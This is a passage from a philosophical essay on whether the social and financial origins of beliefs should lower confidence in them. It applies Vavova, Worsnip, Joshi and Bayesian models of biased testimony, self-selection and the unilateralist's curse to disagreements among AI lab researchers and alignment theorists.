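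Cohen used this to build an argument that many inherited beliefs are irrational. Its first premise is that it is irrational to prefer one belief to its rival when you know you have no good reason for the preference. The second is that you have no good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. The third is that many people can come to see that their grounds are no better. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, because it would imply that a huge number of thoughtful people are irrational in their beliefs.

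Cohen considers one way a believer might escape this problem, which bears directly on disputes between experts. A community that holds a belief usually has a more sophisticated case for it than outsiders realise, so perhaps its members do have better grounds. Theorists know careful versions of the argument that engineers will get only one try, which many lab researchers have never read, while lab researchers know things about training that many theorists have never had to learn. Each side can therefore truthfully call much of the other's criticism superficial. Cohen replies that this only explains how intelligent people end up disagreeing, and doesn't help a particular believer, who has no reason to think the other community's case is less sophisticated than her own.

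### Why an accidental origin may not matter

An accidental origin can't discredit a belief by itself. If it could, hardly any beliefs would survive. Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, imagines that you are waiting for a late friend in a café that also sells used books. You pick up a history book and learn about the economy of a medieval city. You wouldn't have formed these beliefs if your friend had been on time, but if the book is reliable, there is nothing wrong with them.

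The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further. He thought that if your evidence is good, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing inclined you to believe what the evidence supports. On this view, a lab researcher with good evidence can be grateful for the job that led her to it, and a theorist with a good argument can be grateful for the friends who showed it to him. If the evidence or argument is bad, they should give up their beliefs for that reason, not because of the job or the friends.

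Vavova answers Dworkin with a thought experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email you. They hid images in half of the videos to nudge people towards a particular reading of the data, and everyone who saw those images read the data that way. They can't tell you which video you saw.

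You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have seen the harmless video, because you would say the same if you had seen the other one. You may have read the data correctly, but until you have a better way to check, you should be less sure about the puppy.

### White's two doubts

Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, suspects that discoveries like Cohen's add nothing to the existing philosophical problems of disagreement and scepticism.

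White compares two disputes with equal amounts of disagreement, one in which opinion is scattered at random and one in which you can predict people's side from their background. He thinks the second gives you no more reason to lower your confidence than the first. If he is right, Cohen should worry that intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, but how he came to be at Oxford gives him no further reason to worry. Similarly, a listener who already knows that Barnett and Soares disagree about alignment would learn nothing relevant from finding out which of them runs an AI business.

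White considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White concedes that Cohen should still worry. He attributes this worry to disagreement too, because he thinks it hardly matters whether the intelligent people who would disagree with you exist.

Vavova replies that a suspicious origin can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population into the same belief, anyone who found out would have a reason to doubt it. She thinks disagreement and suspicious origins are both evidence of error, but often of different errors. When two people split a restaurant bill and get different totals, one of them has probably made an arithmetic mistake, which they can look for by adding it up again, but a bias would probably affect the second attempt too.

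White also doubts that the worry can be confined to cases like Cohen's. One possible explanation of Cohen's unease is that nobody should trust a piece of reasoning without independent grounds for thinking it reliable, but nobody could meet that standard for all their reasoning at once. You have to rely on your senses to check your memory, for example, and vice versa. White concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to "endorse our own reasoning from within". If so, it isn't clear why Cohen can't do the same.

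### Vavova's principle

Vavova avoids this problem with a less demanding principle: if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. This doesn't require you to prove yourself reliable before you believe anything. Being mistaken, in her sense, includes being irrational or overconfident as well as believing something false.

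The principle depends on the difference between a possible error and a probable one. The experimenter who sent the email also knows that somebody might have shown her a hidden image at some time. But she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have just learned that there is about a one in two chance that you were shown one. Vavova's principle doesn't lead to general scepticism for the same reason, because you could be a brain in a vat but have no evidence that you are.

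Whether Cohen should worry then depends on what else he knows. He had thought Harvard and Oxford equally good at training philosophers, and he still thought so after his years at Oxford. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one of the two universities was producing many people with the wrong view. His only reason to think it was Harvard was the disputed view itself, so he should have become less confident in that view.

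But suppose, in Vavova's hypothetical case, that students tend to be swept along by charismatic teachers, and that Quine was charismatic while the leading philosopher at Oxford was dull. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that the Harvard students had been misled, and he could keep his belief, because he could know these things without relying on his view of the distinction.

Some philosophers would judge Cohen less harshly, because they think the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. Jurors in a hard case may disagree without any of them being irrational, and perhaps the same is true of optimists and pessimists about alignment. Vavova points out that this wouldn't remove the worry, because a person can still fall short of her own standards. If a researcher believes in testing every result equally hard but finds that she has been less strict with the ones she likes,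 she has evidence of a mistake, even if other reasonable people share her conclusion.

### What counts as independent

Vavova says you must judge whether you are likely to be mistaken without relying on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it. This is easy in the experiment with the videos, because you can set aside your beliefs about pets and still know that half the participants saw hidden images. It is much harder when people disagree about what counts as evidence and who counts as an expert.

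Imagine that Ines trains models at an AI company and Martin writes about alignment for a small non-profit. Ines thinks today's alignment methods will probably be enough, mainly because the faults her team fixed in one model stayed fixed in the next. She owns shares in the company, and nearly everyone she has lunch with agrees with her. Martin thinks the methods will probably fail, mainly because he expects engineers to get only one try at a system strong enough to take over. He came to the subject through a reading group of people worried about AI, most of whom are now his friends.

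If Ines and Martin set nothing aside when they check their own beliefs, both will approve of what they find. Ines will reason that the methods are working and that her job let her see this, so the job has improved her judgement. Martin will reason that there will be only one try and that hardly anyone outside his reading group had noticed, so he was lucky to find the group. Both are making the same mistake as the person who reasons that pet therapy works, so she must have seen the harmless video.

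Now suppose Ines and Martin set aside everything that optimists and pessimists dispute. That includes far more than the conclusion, because the two camps also disagree about whether good behaviour in today's models is evidence about later ones, and whether people who train models are better judges of the danger. Ines became more optimistic in her second year, when the company gave her a large block of shares and the fixes also turned out to last. If the fixes were strong evidence, they probably explain why she changed her mind. If they were weak evidence, the shares look like a better explanation. But she has set aside how strong the evidence was. Martin became gloomier after he joined the reading group, and he can't tell whether he was learning or just picking up the group's mood unless he can say whether the essays they read were any good.

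So neither of them can show that their beliefs came from a process that would have led them to the same view whether or not it was true. To show that, they would need some idea of what a sound process would have led them to believe, and they have discarded everything they could use to work that out.

Vavova discusses an extreme case of this, in which all of Cohen's beliefs rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets that belief aside, he has no others by which to judge himself. Her principle then doesn't require him to change his mind. She thinks this is right, because evidence counts against a belief only if you can take some other things for granted.

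That may be a fair verdict on someone whose entire picture of the world is in question, but it would be too lenient on Ines and Martin. If they could set aside whatever the other side disputes, each would become harder to criticise the more they disagreed. A researcher could then avoid having her motives examined just by disputing the psychology of motives as well.

Under Vavova's actual rule, they have to set aside less. Ines can't rely on the lasting fixes, and Martin can't rely on his argument that there will be only one try, but both can still use a good deal that neither camp seriously disputes. Ines can keep the evidence that sponsors affect the conclusions of drug trials. She can also check her own records. If she reran alarming tests three times and reassuring ones only once, she has probably found a fault in her reasoning without needing to know how hard alignment is. Martin can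 count how many of the replies to his favourite essays he has read to the end. He can also look up what he predicted about models that have since come out, and what he said when a prediction failed.

Even this evidence isn't perfectly neutral. Ines may answer that alarming results usually come from broken tests, so it makes sense to check them more often. Whether that is true depends partly on how often models misbehave, which is itself disputed. Vavova admits that philosophers still have to say more about what counts as independent. But evidence can be more or less independent, and Ines's records are much more independent than her opinion of her fixes, even if someone could argue about both.

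Ines's case also differs from Cohen's. His problem arose because he thought the two universities equally good, whereas Ines thinks her company is a better place to learn about alignment than Martin's reading group. If she thinks this because her colleagues are optimistic and optimism is correct, she is arguing in a circle. If she thinks it because engineers in other fields predict failures better than outsiders do, she has an independent reason, like Cohen's in the story about the dull professor. Martin will reply that experience with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and whether it does is part of the dispute about alignment. Ines's reason therefore gives some support to her views about today's models, but much less to her views about superintelligence.

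### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

Ines might still wonder whether owning shares is by itself a reason for doubt, before anyone looks at her records. Alex Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that it can be. One of his examples is a billionaire who has thought about economic policy and sincerely concluded, with sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. But the belief suits him so well that it would be quite a coincidence if unbiased reasoning had led him to it.

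Worsnip relies on research into motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish to believe something biases how she handles the evidence. She may look mainly for evidence on one side, give that evidence too much weight, or read a result as favourable when it isn't. She usually doesn't notice, and feels that she has simply followed the arguments. Psychologists have found this in people of every political persuasion and level of education, so Worsnip thinks we should take it seriously as an explanation whenever a belief is convenient. If motivated reasoning produced the belief, we would expect it to be convenient, and otherwise its convenience is a coincidence. Since coincidences do happen, a belief's convenience is evidence of motivated reasoning but not proof of it.

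Worsnip's argument has three steps. If your belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it. Evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational. When you get evidence that a belief is irrational, you should become less confident in it, though Worsnip doesn't think you always have to give it up.

This also gives him an answer to White about disagreement. If opinions are scattered at random, you can infer at most that one side has reasoned badly, but if they line up with people's interests, it becomes more likely that both sides have. A listener who learns that the optimists mostly work for AI companies and the pessimists mostly belong to a worried community therefore learns more than that the two groups disagree.

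The last of the three steps is the controversial one. Some philosophers hold that you should keep a convenient belief if the evidence supports it and drop it if the evidence doesn't, and that its convenience makes no difference. This is hard to fault as a description of an ideal reasoner, but Worsnip thinks it belongs to a distorting kind of ideal theory. Ines's case shows the problem. She already believes that the evidence supports her, and she would believe this even if she were biased. Telling her to follow the evidence doesn't help, because she would have to rely on the same judgment that may be biased.

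Worsnip distinguishes two ways in which a belief can be convenient. It might suit you for the belief to be true, or the belief might be comfortable to hold, for instance because it spares you a painful choice. Optimism is convenient for Ines in both ways. If today's methods are enough, she will probably live to enjoy her shares, and believing that they are enough spares her from choosing between a job she likes and the safety of everyone she knows. Pessimism isn't convenient for Martin in the first way, because he would presumably prefer not to die. It may be convenient in the second, since it lets him see his work as important and keeps him in agreement with his friends. So convenience counts more against Ines's belief than Martin's, if she really is an optimist. It counts very little against the many AI company employees who think their own work might kill everyone.

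The most convenient beliefs on both sides may be about method. One of Worsnip's examples is a religious philosopher whose theory of evidence happens to protect her faith. She argues, on secular grounds, that people needn't give up their convictions when they discover where those convictions came from. Ines, who is good at experiments, may be drawn to the view that theory without experiments is worthless, while Martin, who has never trained a large model, may be drawn to the view that experiments on today's models can't tell us much. Either view could be right, but each spares the person who holds it a lot of work. This makes it even harder for them to agree on what is independent, because their interests may also have influenced their ideas about what counts as evidence.

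### When beliefs follow social rewards

Joshi asks when people are likely to adopt whatever belief their community rewards. He gives three conditions: being wrong harms the individual very little, other people scrutinise the belief closely, and the evidence is complex and hard to check. When all three hold, he thinks people tend to believe what brings them approval, without noticing it. Politics and religion are his main examples.

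He also thinks such beliefs were never justified. If you see a red sheet of paper and then learn that the room has a red light, you were justified in thinking the paper red until you learned about the light. But if someone believes something in order to fit in, her belief is unjustified from the start, even if she has never thought about her incentives. Finding out about her motive only reveals the existing fault.

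Joshi's condition about the harm of being wrong covers only the harm a person suffers from her own mistake, so it can be met even when the subject is human extinction. His example is Susan, who thinks climate change is nonsense. Society, including Susan, could suffer terribly if it acted on her view. But her private opinion has almost no effect on what society does, so she loses almost nothing by being wrong, whereas she might lose her friends by disagreeing with them. Most lab researchers and theorists are in a similar position. If a superintelligent AI kills everyone, they will die whatever any one of them believed.

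Both camps include exceptions. A chief executive, or an evaluator who can stop a release, might help cause the disaster by being wrong. Some theorists act on their beliefs in private life, where Joshi thinks people have strong reasons to be accurate. A theorist who turns down a better job, stops paying into a pension and decides not to have children will lose a great deal if he is mistaken. An optimist who pays into a pension and is mistaken loses very little, since the money would have been no use to her. The condition therefore fits an ordinary lab researcher somewhat better than it fits a theorist who has arranged his life around expecting disaster.

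Whether the condition about scrutiny holds depends on whose approval a person needs. Joshi suggests identifying the groups that can most affect your career and social life, then asking which claims they would punish you for denying. Some lab researchers may be punished for denying optimistic claims, given how people in Silicon Valley use the word "doomer". But Anthropic's senior staff say in public that AI could kill everyone, so a worried employee there is hardly defying the people above her. She might have more trouble if she said the company should stop building models. She may also care more about her friends' approval than her managers', and friends who work in AI safety may reward her for worrying.

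Theorists belong to a smaller community. The survey by Berg and colleagues found that they tend to overestimate how gloomy their colleagues are, so a hopeful theorist could keep quiet to avoid disapproval that would never have come. But nobody has shown that theorists who become more hopeful lose jobs or friends, and Dalrymple became much more hopeful without leaving the field.

Joshi adds that the kind of reaction matters. If you say that aliens built the pyramids, people will be puzzled or amused but not angry, because beliefs about the pyramids don't divide one group from another. Several former AI company employees responded to the warnings of September 2026 by laughing. This suggests that they don't treat optimism as a sign of loyalty, although ridicule can also pressure people to conform.

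The condition about complexity holds for optimists and pessimists alike when the subject is superintelligence, but not for a claim such as "this model passed this test", which a colleague can check in an afternoon. A lab researcher can be reliable about test results and still let her social life influence what she thinks they mean for the future. A theorist can likewise report an argument accurately and then exaggerate how much it proves.

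Anyone with an opinion about a large public controversy is likely to meet the conditions about cost and complexity. Scrutiny is therefore the main way to distinguish one person from another, and it varies more between individuals than between the two camps. Even a person who meets all three conditions may have reached her view for good reasons. Joshi recommends holding a belief that meets them with less confidence, but he doesn't recommend switching to the opposite. A contrarian who rejects whatever his friends believe avoids this particular problem but can still be wrong for other reasons.

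### A reason to investigate

Most of this debate is about whether someone should change her mind when she learns where one of her beliefs came from. But learning this can also give her a reason to investigate while keeping the belief.

Suppose your car has just passed its inspection, and you read that one of the three hundred garages in your city has been faking its certificates. It would make sense to ring your garage, but not to conclude that your brakes don't work. If your garage admits that it faked nine certificates out of ten, you should stop trusting yours. If you learn that a different garage did the faking, the report gives you no reason to doubt your certificate.

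Your description of the facts became more precise, but the facts stayed the same. The influences on Ines and Martin can also be described more or less precisely. "She owns shares in the company" is a vague description that should make her a little uneasy. "She reran every alarming test and never reran a reassuring one" is precise enough that she should lose some confidence. "She reached her view as a student, before she had heard of the company" would remove most of the worry about the shares, but some other worries would remain. People who accuse each other of such influences usually have only the vague description but argue as if they had the precise one.

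Ines and Martin can therefore start by finding out more about the influence, from old notes and records of when they changed their minds. This will often fail, because people are bad at reconstructing why they came to believe something. They can then look for more evidence about alignment. An astronomer might first have doubted that the Sun goes round the Earth because his father, whom he hated, believed it. Once he has a doctorate in astronomy, he doesn't need to worry about this, because his evidence is so strong that his feelings about his father hardly matter. Nobody has evidence that strong about superintelligence, so looking for more can reduce Ines and Martin's worry but can't get rid of it.

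They can also show their evidence to someone who doesn't share the influence. If Ines's test results convince a statistician who owns no shares and has no friends in the industry, that is some reason to think the results support her view. Martin could try his argument on an engineer who has never met his reading group. Suitable judges are scarce, because anyone who spends long enough on alignment to follow the details is likely to end up working for an AI company or making friends among the worried. A judge's agreement also can't show that Ines was unbiased when she formed her view, only that her evidence was good enough to convince someone with no stake in the conclusion.

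You can have a reason to investigate a belief without having a duty to. If you lose interest in whether your certificate is genuine and take the bus instead, you may not be irrational. Similarly, Martin can keep his view and stop worrying about where it came from, provided that what he has learned so far casts only slight doubt on it. But people can acquire a duty from their work. If Ines writes the report that determines whether her company releases a model, other people depend on her judgement, and she owes it to them to find out whether the shares have affected it.

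## How far should a listener discount a biased or self-selected speaker?

Ines can go through her old test records, but most people who hear her opinion can't, so they have to decide how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, provides an answer once we put numbers on her expertise and her bias. All the numbers for Ines and Martin below are invented. They show which facts about a speaker matter and roughly how much, but they aren't evidence of how hard alignment is.

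### One biased speaker

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1, because it is three times as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The prior is the probability you give the claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the probability you give it afterward.

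Let H be the claim that today's methods will suffice for alignment, and suppose your prior is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. You ask an unbiased expert, who answers either "safe" or "unsafe". If H is true, she says "safe" with probability 0.9. If H is false, she says "safe" with probability 0.3, because even a good expert can miss a problem in systems that nobody has built. The likelihood ratio of her "safe" is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so your odds become 3 to 1 and your posterior is 0.75.

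Ines has the same expertise as the unbiased expert, but 70% of the time she says "safe" because of her job, whatever the evidence. The rest of the time she answers as that expert would.

- If H is true, she says "safe" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.
- If H is false, she says "safe" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

The ratio is now about 1.23 and your posterior about 0.55. It makes no difference to you whether Ines is lying or has fooled herself, since you hear the same word either way.

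Hearing her say "safe" should never lower your probability for H below your prior of 0.5, because however biased she is in this way, she is at least as likely to say it when H is true as when it is false. Her bias is an undercutting reason, so it can move you back towards your prior but not past it. Someone who hears a shareholder say that alignment is going well and concludes that it must be going badly has overcorrected.

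| How often Ines says "safe" regardless | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Posterior after "safe" | Posterior after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 10% of the time | 2.46 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 0.59 | 0.125 |
| 70% | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.125 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.50 | never happens |

A bias that decides only half of Ines's answers removes more than 60% of the effect her reassurance would have had without it.

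A biased speaker's case can leave a listener less confident in a claim than before, but only if the speaker gives arguments and not just a verdict. *Biased information as anti-information* gives an example in which each argument for a claim has a quality score. The scores average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. A partisan has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score between 1.07 and 1.10. All four are better than average, but the best of ten should score about 1.36 if the claim is true and 1.26 if it is false. His best falls short of both, and by more if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.40, so the four arguments count against the claim. If he had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would have a ratio of 1.29 and count slightly in its favour.

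When a speaker has searched hard for supporting evidence, a weak result can count against their conclusion. If a company ran a hundred audits and its four favourites are only mildly reassuring, you should become more worried. Similarly, you should become less worried about disaster if a community has spent twenty years looking for reasons to expect it and its best arguments are only fair. In practice, outsiders seldom know how many audits or arguments a speaker has left out.

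### Testimony against interest

Now suppose Ines says "unsafe". She can do so only in the 30% of cases where she answers honestly, so the probability that she gives this answer is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 if H is true and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if it is false. Her warning is therefore seven times as likely if today's methods will fail. The ratio for an unbiased expert is the same, 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7, so either expert's warning lowers your probability for H to 0.125. Ines's bias makes her warn less often, 12% of the time instead of 40%, but it doesn't weaken the evidence her warning provides.

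Hearing Ines say "unsafe" should also make you trust her more. If you began by thinking she was equally likely to be unbiased or to have the 70% bias, hearing "unsafe" would cut the chance that she is biased from 50% to 23%, while hearing "safe" would raise it to 59%. Psychologists have begun to study how what people say affects how far others trust them, for example in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018).

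American courts rely on similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, but a rule quoted by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, makes an exception for some statements by people who can't testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

Some political scientists think a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice to foreign policy. She argues that when an adviser unexpectedly recommends against the policy he is known to favour, he alerts a leader to its dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

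That seems to conflict with the calculation for Ines, whose warning is worth exactly as much as a neutral expert's. But the bias works differently in the two cases. Ines's bias sometimes replaces her judgement altogether, while in the model in *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008), bias changes how much evidence a speaker needs. A newspaper gets imperfect information about which presidential candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if the information is favourable enough. A left-leaning paper needs less evidence to endorse the Democrat and therefore more to endorse the Republican.

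Suppose a left-leaning paper sets its bar for endorsing the Democrat one standard deviation below average. It endorses him 84% of the time, and its information then favours him by only 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.80 for a neutral paper's endorsement. But when it endorses the Republican, its information favours the Republican by 1.53 on average, so readers should give this endorsement nearly twice the weight of a neutral one. Similarly, if Ines's shares make her demand unusually strong evidence before she says "unsafe", her warning deserves more weight than an unbiased expert's.

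Knight and Chiang tested whether voters reason like this. They used surveys of about 32,000 people during the American elections of 2000 and 2004 to compare how a newspaper's readers intended to vote before and after it published its endorsement. They estimated that surprising endorsements in 2000, by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, won over about 3% of readers. Predictable ones, by the *New York Times* for Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* for George W. Bush, won over less than 1%. The result isn't very robust, because it lost statistical significance when Knight and Chiang judged each paper's leaning by the politics of its area instead of its readers. Still, it suggests that ordinary people can discount a biased source without ignoring it.

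To use testimony against interest, you have to know which way the speaker's interests point. An AI company employee who says "unsafe" is speaking against her financial interest, but she may be agreeing with her friends. If those friends lead her to say "unsafe" regardless 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio against H is only about 1.25, and your probability for H should end at 0.44 instead of 0.125. Which figure is closer depends on whether money or friendship influences her more. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement is unusually helpful evidence because outsiders know roughly what he expected it to cost him.

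A listener also has to consider how the speaker chose what to report, because the same true statement can support opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that is weighted to land either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If she picked those three flips before seeing the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If her rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

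Warnings from insiders reach the public through a similar filter. Imagine a company with a hundred researchers like Ines, each forming her view independently. Even if today's methods will suffice, there is a 95% chance that at least one researcher says "unsafe", and if the methods will fail, at least one is practically certain to say so. If journalists report any such warning, you learn almost nothing about H from hearing that one researcher has resigned in alarm. The proportion who say "unsafe" is much more informative, since you would expect about 3 in the hundred if H is true and 21 if it is false.

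### Several speakers

Martin, the theorist, has the opposite bias. He says "unsafe" regardless 70% of the time and otherwise answers as the unbiased expert would. The probability that he says "unsafe" is 0.73 if H is true and 0.91 if H is false, a ratio of about 1.25 against H. If Ines says "safe" and Martin says "unsafe", you multiply your odds by 1.23 and divide them by 1.25, which leaves your probability of H at 0.50, almost where you started.

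If both experts had been unbiased, you would have multiplied the odds by 3 and divided them by 7, ending at a probability of 0.30. The result is below 0.50 because these experts seldom raise false alarms, so their warnings count for more than their reassurance. Hearing a biased speaker from each side, which people sometimes hope will balance things out, only returns you to your prior here, and you lose what two unbiased experts could have told you.

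Yudkowsky is more hopeful. He thinks that two clever advocates, one for each side, are almost as good as one curious inquirer, at least for a simple question with two possible answers. But he assumes that the advocates can state only true facts, though they choose which to mention. Between them they have a motive to reveal every relevant fact, which you can then weigh yourself. Ines and Martin gave you only their verdicts, so you would learn much more by asking Ines for her test results and Martin for his argument, provided you can follow them.

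Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because a partisan selected it. A listener who is annoyed by an argument probably already knows the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding more. Suspicion is most warranted when the listener is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

Multiplying the ratios for Ines and Martin assumed independence, which means that once you know whether H is true, hearing one of them doesn't help you predict what the other will say. Real experts read the same papers and talk to each other, and this can matter more than their bias. If ten unbiased experts say "safe", the odds in favour of H are 59,049 to 1 if they reached that view independently, but only 3 to 1 if they are all repeating the conclusion of one audit.

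When speakers share a bias, their unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence than one speaker's word. If ten researchers like Ines, each with her own separate 70% bias, all said "safe", your probability for H would rise to 0.89, since even weak evidence adds up. But if there is a single 70% chance that company culture makes all ten say "safe", and otherwise all ten judge independently and honestly, their unanimous "safe" raises it only to 0.53, less than the 0.55 you would reach after hearing one of them. Ten honest experts would all say "safe" only about a third of the time even if H were true, so complete agreement suggests that the culture produced the answers, and the majority's reassurance would be more convincing if two or three of the ten dissented.

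The same applies to ten theorists from one reading group. To judge how much their agreement is worth, a listener should ask how often people in the group disagree about anything important.

### Selection without bias

A group can also give a misleading impression when everyone in it is honest and careful. Suppose that estimates of AI risk among everyone who could work on AI follow a normal distribution, and that people join a field worried about AI risk if their estimate is more than one standard deviation above the average. About 16% of people would join, and their average estimate would be 1.53 standard deviations above the population's, even though nobody had changed their mind or said anything they didn't believe.

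Now suppose that alarming new evidence raises everyone's estimate by one standard deviation, while the threshold for joining stays at 1 on the old scale. Half the population now joins, but the average estimate among those who join rises only from 1.53 to 1.80, because many of the newcomers are only just worried enough to join.

| Average estimate of everyone | Share who join | Average estimate of those who join |
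|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 1.37 |
| 0 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.80 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.29 |

A journalist who interviewed only alignment researchers would hear much the same thing in the first three of these worlds and learn little about the evidence, because the researchers' worry barely depends on it. She would learn much more from the share of people who joined, which differs enormously between those worlds.

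Selection into AI companies can work the same way in reverse. If people become builders when their estimate of the danger is below −1, then 16% do so, and their estimates average −1.53. If bad news then raises everyone's estimate by one standard deviation, only 2% still want to build, and their estimates average −1.37, so they are nearly as calm as the builders were before. Outsiders who treated calm among builders as a sign that things were going well would miss almost the whole change.

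The share of people who join is a good guide only if the threshold stays the same, and it often won't. Donors might create hundreds of jobs in AI safety, which would attract people who are only moderately worried. If the threshold fell from 1 to 0 and nobody's estimate changed, half the population would join, as in the bad-news case, but the joiners would average 0.80 instead of 1.80. So if the field grows and its members are slightly more worried on average than before, the evidence has probably got worse. If it grows and they are much less worried on average, joining has probably just become easier. High salaries at AI companies can similarly attract people who are quite worried, which may partly explain why so many of them work there.

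To use the share, you also need to know how many people are in the whole group. Outsiders can count alignment researchers, but they can't easily count the people who considered the field and decided against it.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate the size of a similar effect using older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, where "optimistic" means expecting it soon. Researchers who worked directly on general AI expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the bias from selection, and argues that most of the bias should be in the smaller group. A small group selected from one end of a bell curve is further from the overall average than everyone else is. In the original case, the 16% who join are on average 1.53 standard deviations above the overall average, while the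 84% who stay out are only 0.29 below it.

But the gap is an upper limit on the effect of self-selection, because the specialists may also have known more or, as people often are, been too hopeful about their own projects. The threshold model also leaves out knowledge. If some people joined because they had noticed something real, an outsider who corrects their average all the way back to 0 discards what they noticed.

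### The unilateralist's curse

Selection is strongest when a single person or company decides what happens to everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several well-meaning parties can take a step that affects them all. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm, and everyone else's caution made no difference once he was confident enough to import about a dozen. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

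In their model, each party's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Each party acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is a mistake, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single party has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

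The highest estimate also gets further from the truth as the group grows. The more optimistic of two parties overestimates the value by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the most optimistic of ten by 1.54, and the most optimistic of a hundred by 2.51. Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value.

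If only the most optimistic of ten equally informed AI developers builds a dangerous new system, that developer's leaders will tend to be much too optimistic, even if they own no shares, care only about the common good and reason without bias. So even if outsiders could show that the people who build AI underestimate the danger, that alone wouldn't establish that money was the cause.

The developer can correct for this. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that before acting, each party should ask what the value would be if its own estimate were the highest. If the true value and the errors both follow bell curves, the only party able to act should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0. If two parties can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. A listener can make a similar correction to the developer's estimate.

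Real AI companies fit the model only roughly. The model assumes that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, but several companies are building at once, and some build because they expect a rival to do so anyway. They also share a lot of evidence, so their errors are not independent. If half the variance in their errors came from shared sources, the most optimistic of ten would overshoot by 1.09 standard deviations on average instead of 1.54, but all ten could then be wrong in the same direction.

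A vote among the companies wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people who could have gained the ability to do something chose not to because they thought doing it was a bad idea. A poll of everyone who can build frontier AI therefore leaves out people who might have founded an AI company but were too worried to do it.

The curse can also cause too much caution. When any one party can block a step, the most pessimistic one decides, as when a single permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If any one of ten equally informed regulators could ban a new model, the decisive estimate would on average be 1.54 standard deviations too pessimistic. Public debate can have a similar effect even when nobody has a veto. If ten careful people study AI risk and only the most frightened writes a book about it, readers will see the highest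 of the ten risk estimates and may assume it is typical.

### The unknown size of the bias

All these calculations reduce an expert's testimony to "safe" or "unsafe", but experts also give reasons, and a listener who can check those reasons has less need to estimate the expert's bias. The calculations also assume how much an honest expert knows. If an unbiased expert said "safe" with probability 0.6 when H is true and 0.5 when it is false, her reassurance would raise your probability of H only from 0.50 to 0.55. Ines's 70% bias would reduce that posterior to 0.51, so the bias would make little difference. How much lab researchers' bias matters therefore depends on whether anyone, biased or not, can yet tell how alignment will turn out.

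Above all, nobody knows how large the bias is. With a bias of 10%, Ines's "safe" takes you to 0.71, and with a bias of 90% it takes you to 0.52. Studies of drug trials and toxicologists give reason to expect some bias, but they don't show how much to expect from an AI company employee. To judge a single statement, you can use the average of your guesses. For example, if you think it equally likely that Ines has no bias or a 70% bias, you can treat her as having a 35% bias, which takes you to 0.63.

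Listeners who already disagree about alignment will draw different conclusions about a speaker's bias from what she says. Suppose two listeners both think there is a 50% chance that Ines has the 70% bias, but the optimist gives H a probability of 0.9 and the pessimist gives it 0.1. When Ines says "safe", the optimist raises the chance that she is biased only to 53%, because he thinks an honest expert would probably have said the same. The pessimist raises it to 69%. Neither has made a mistake, but the pessimist now has more reason to discount the next optimistic thing Ines says. With Martin, the optimist becomes more suspicious.

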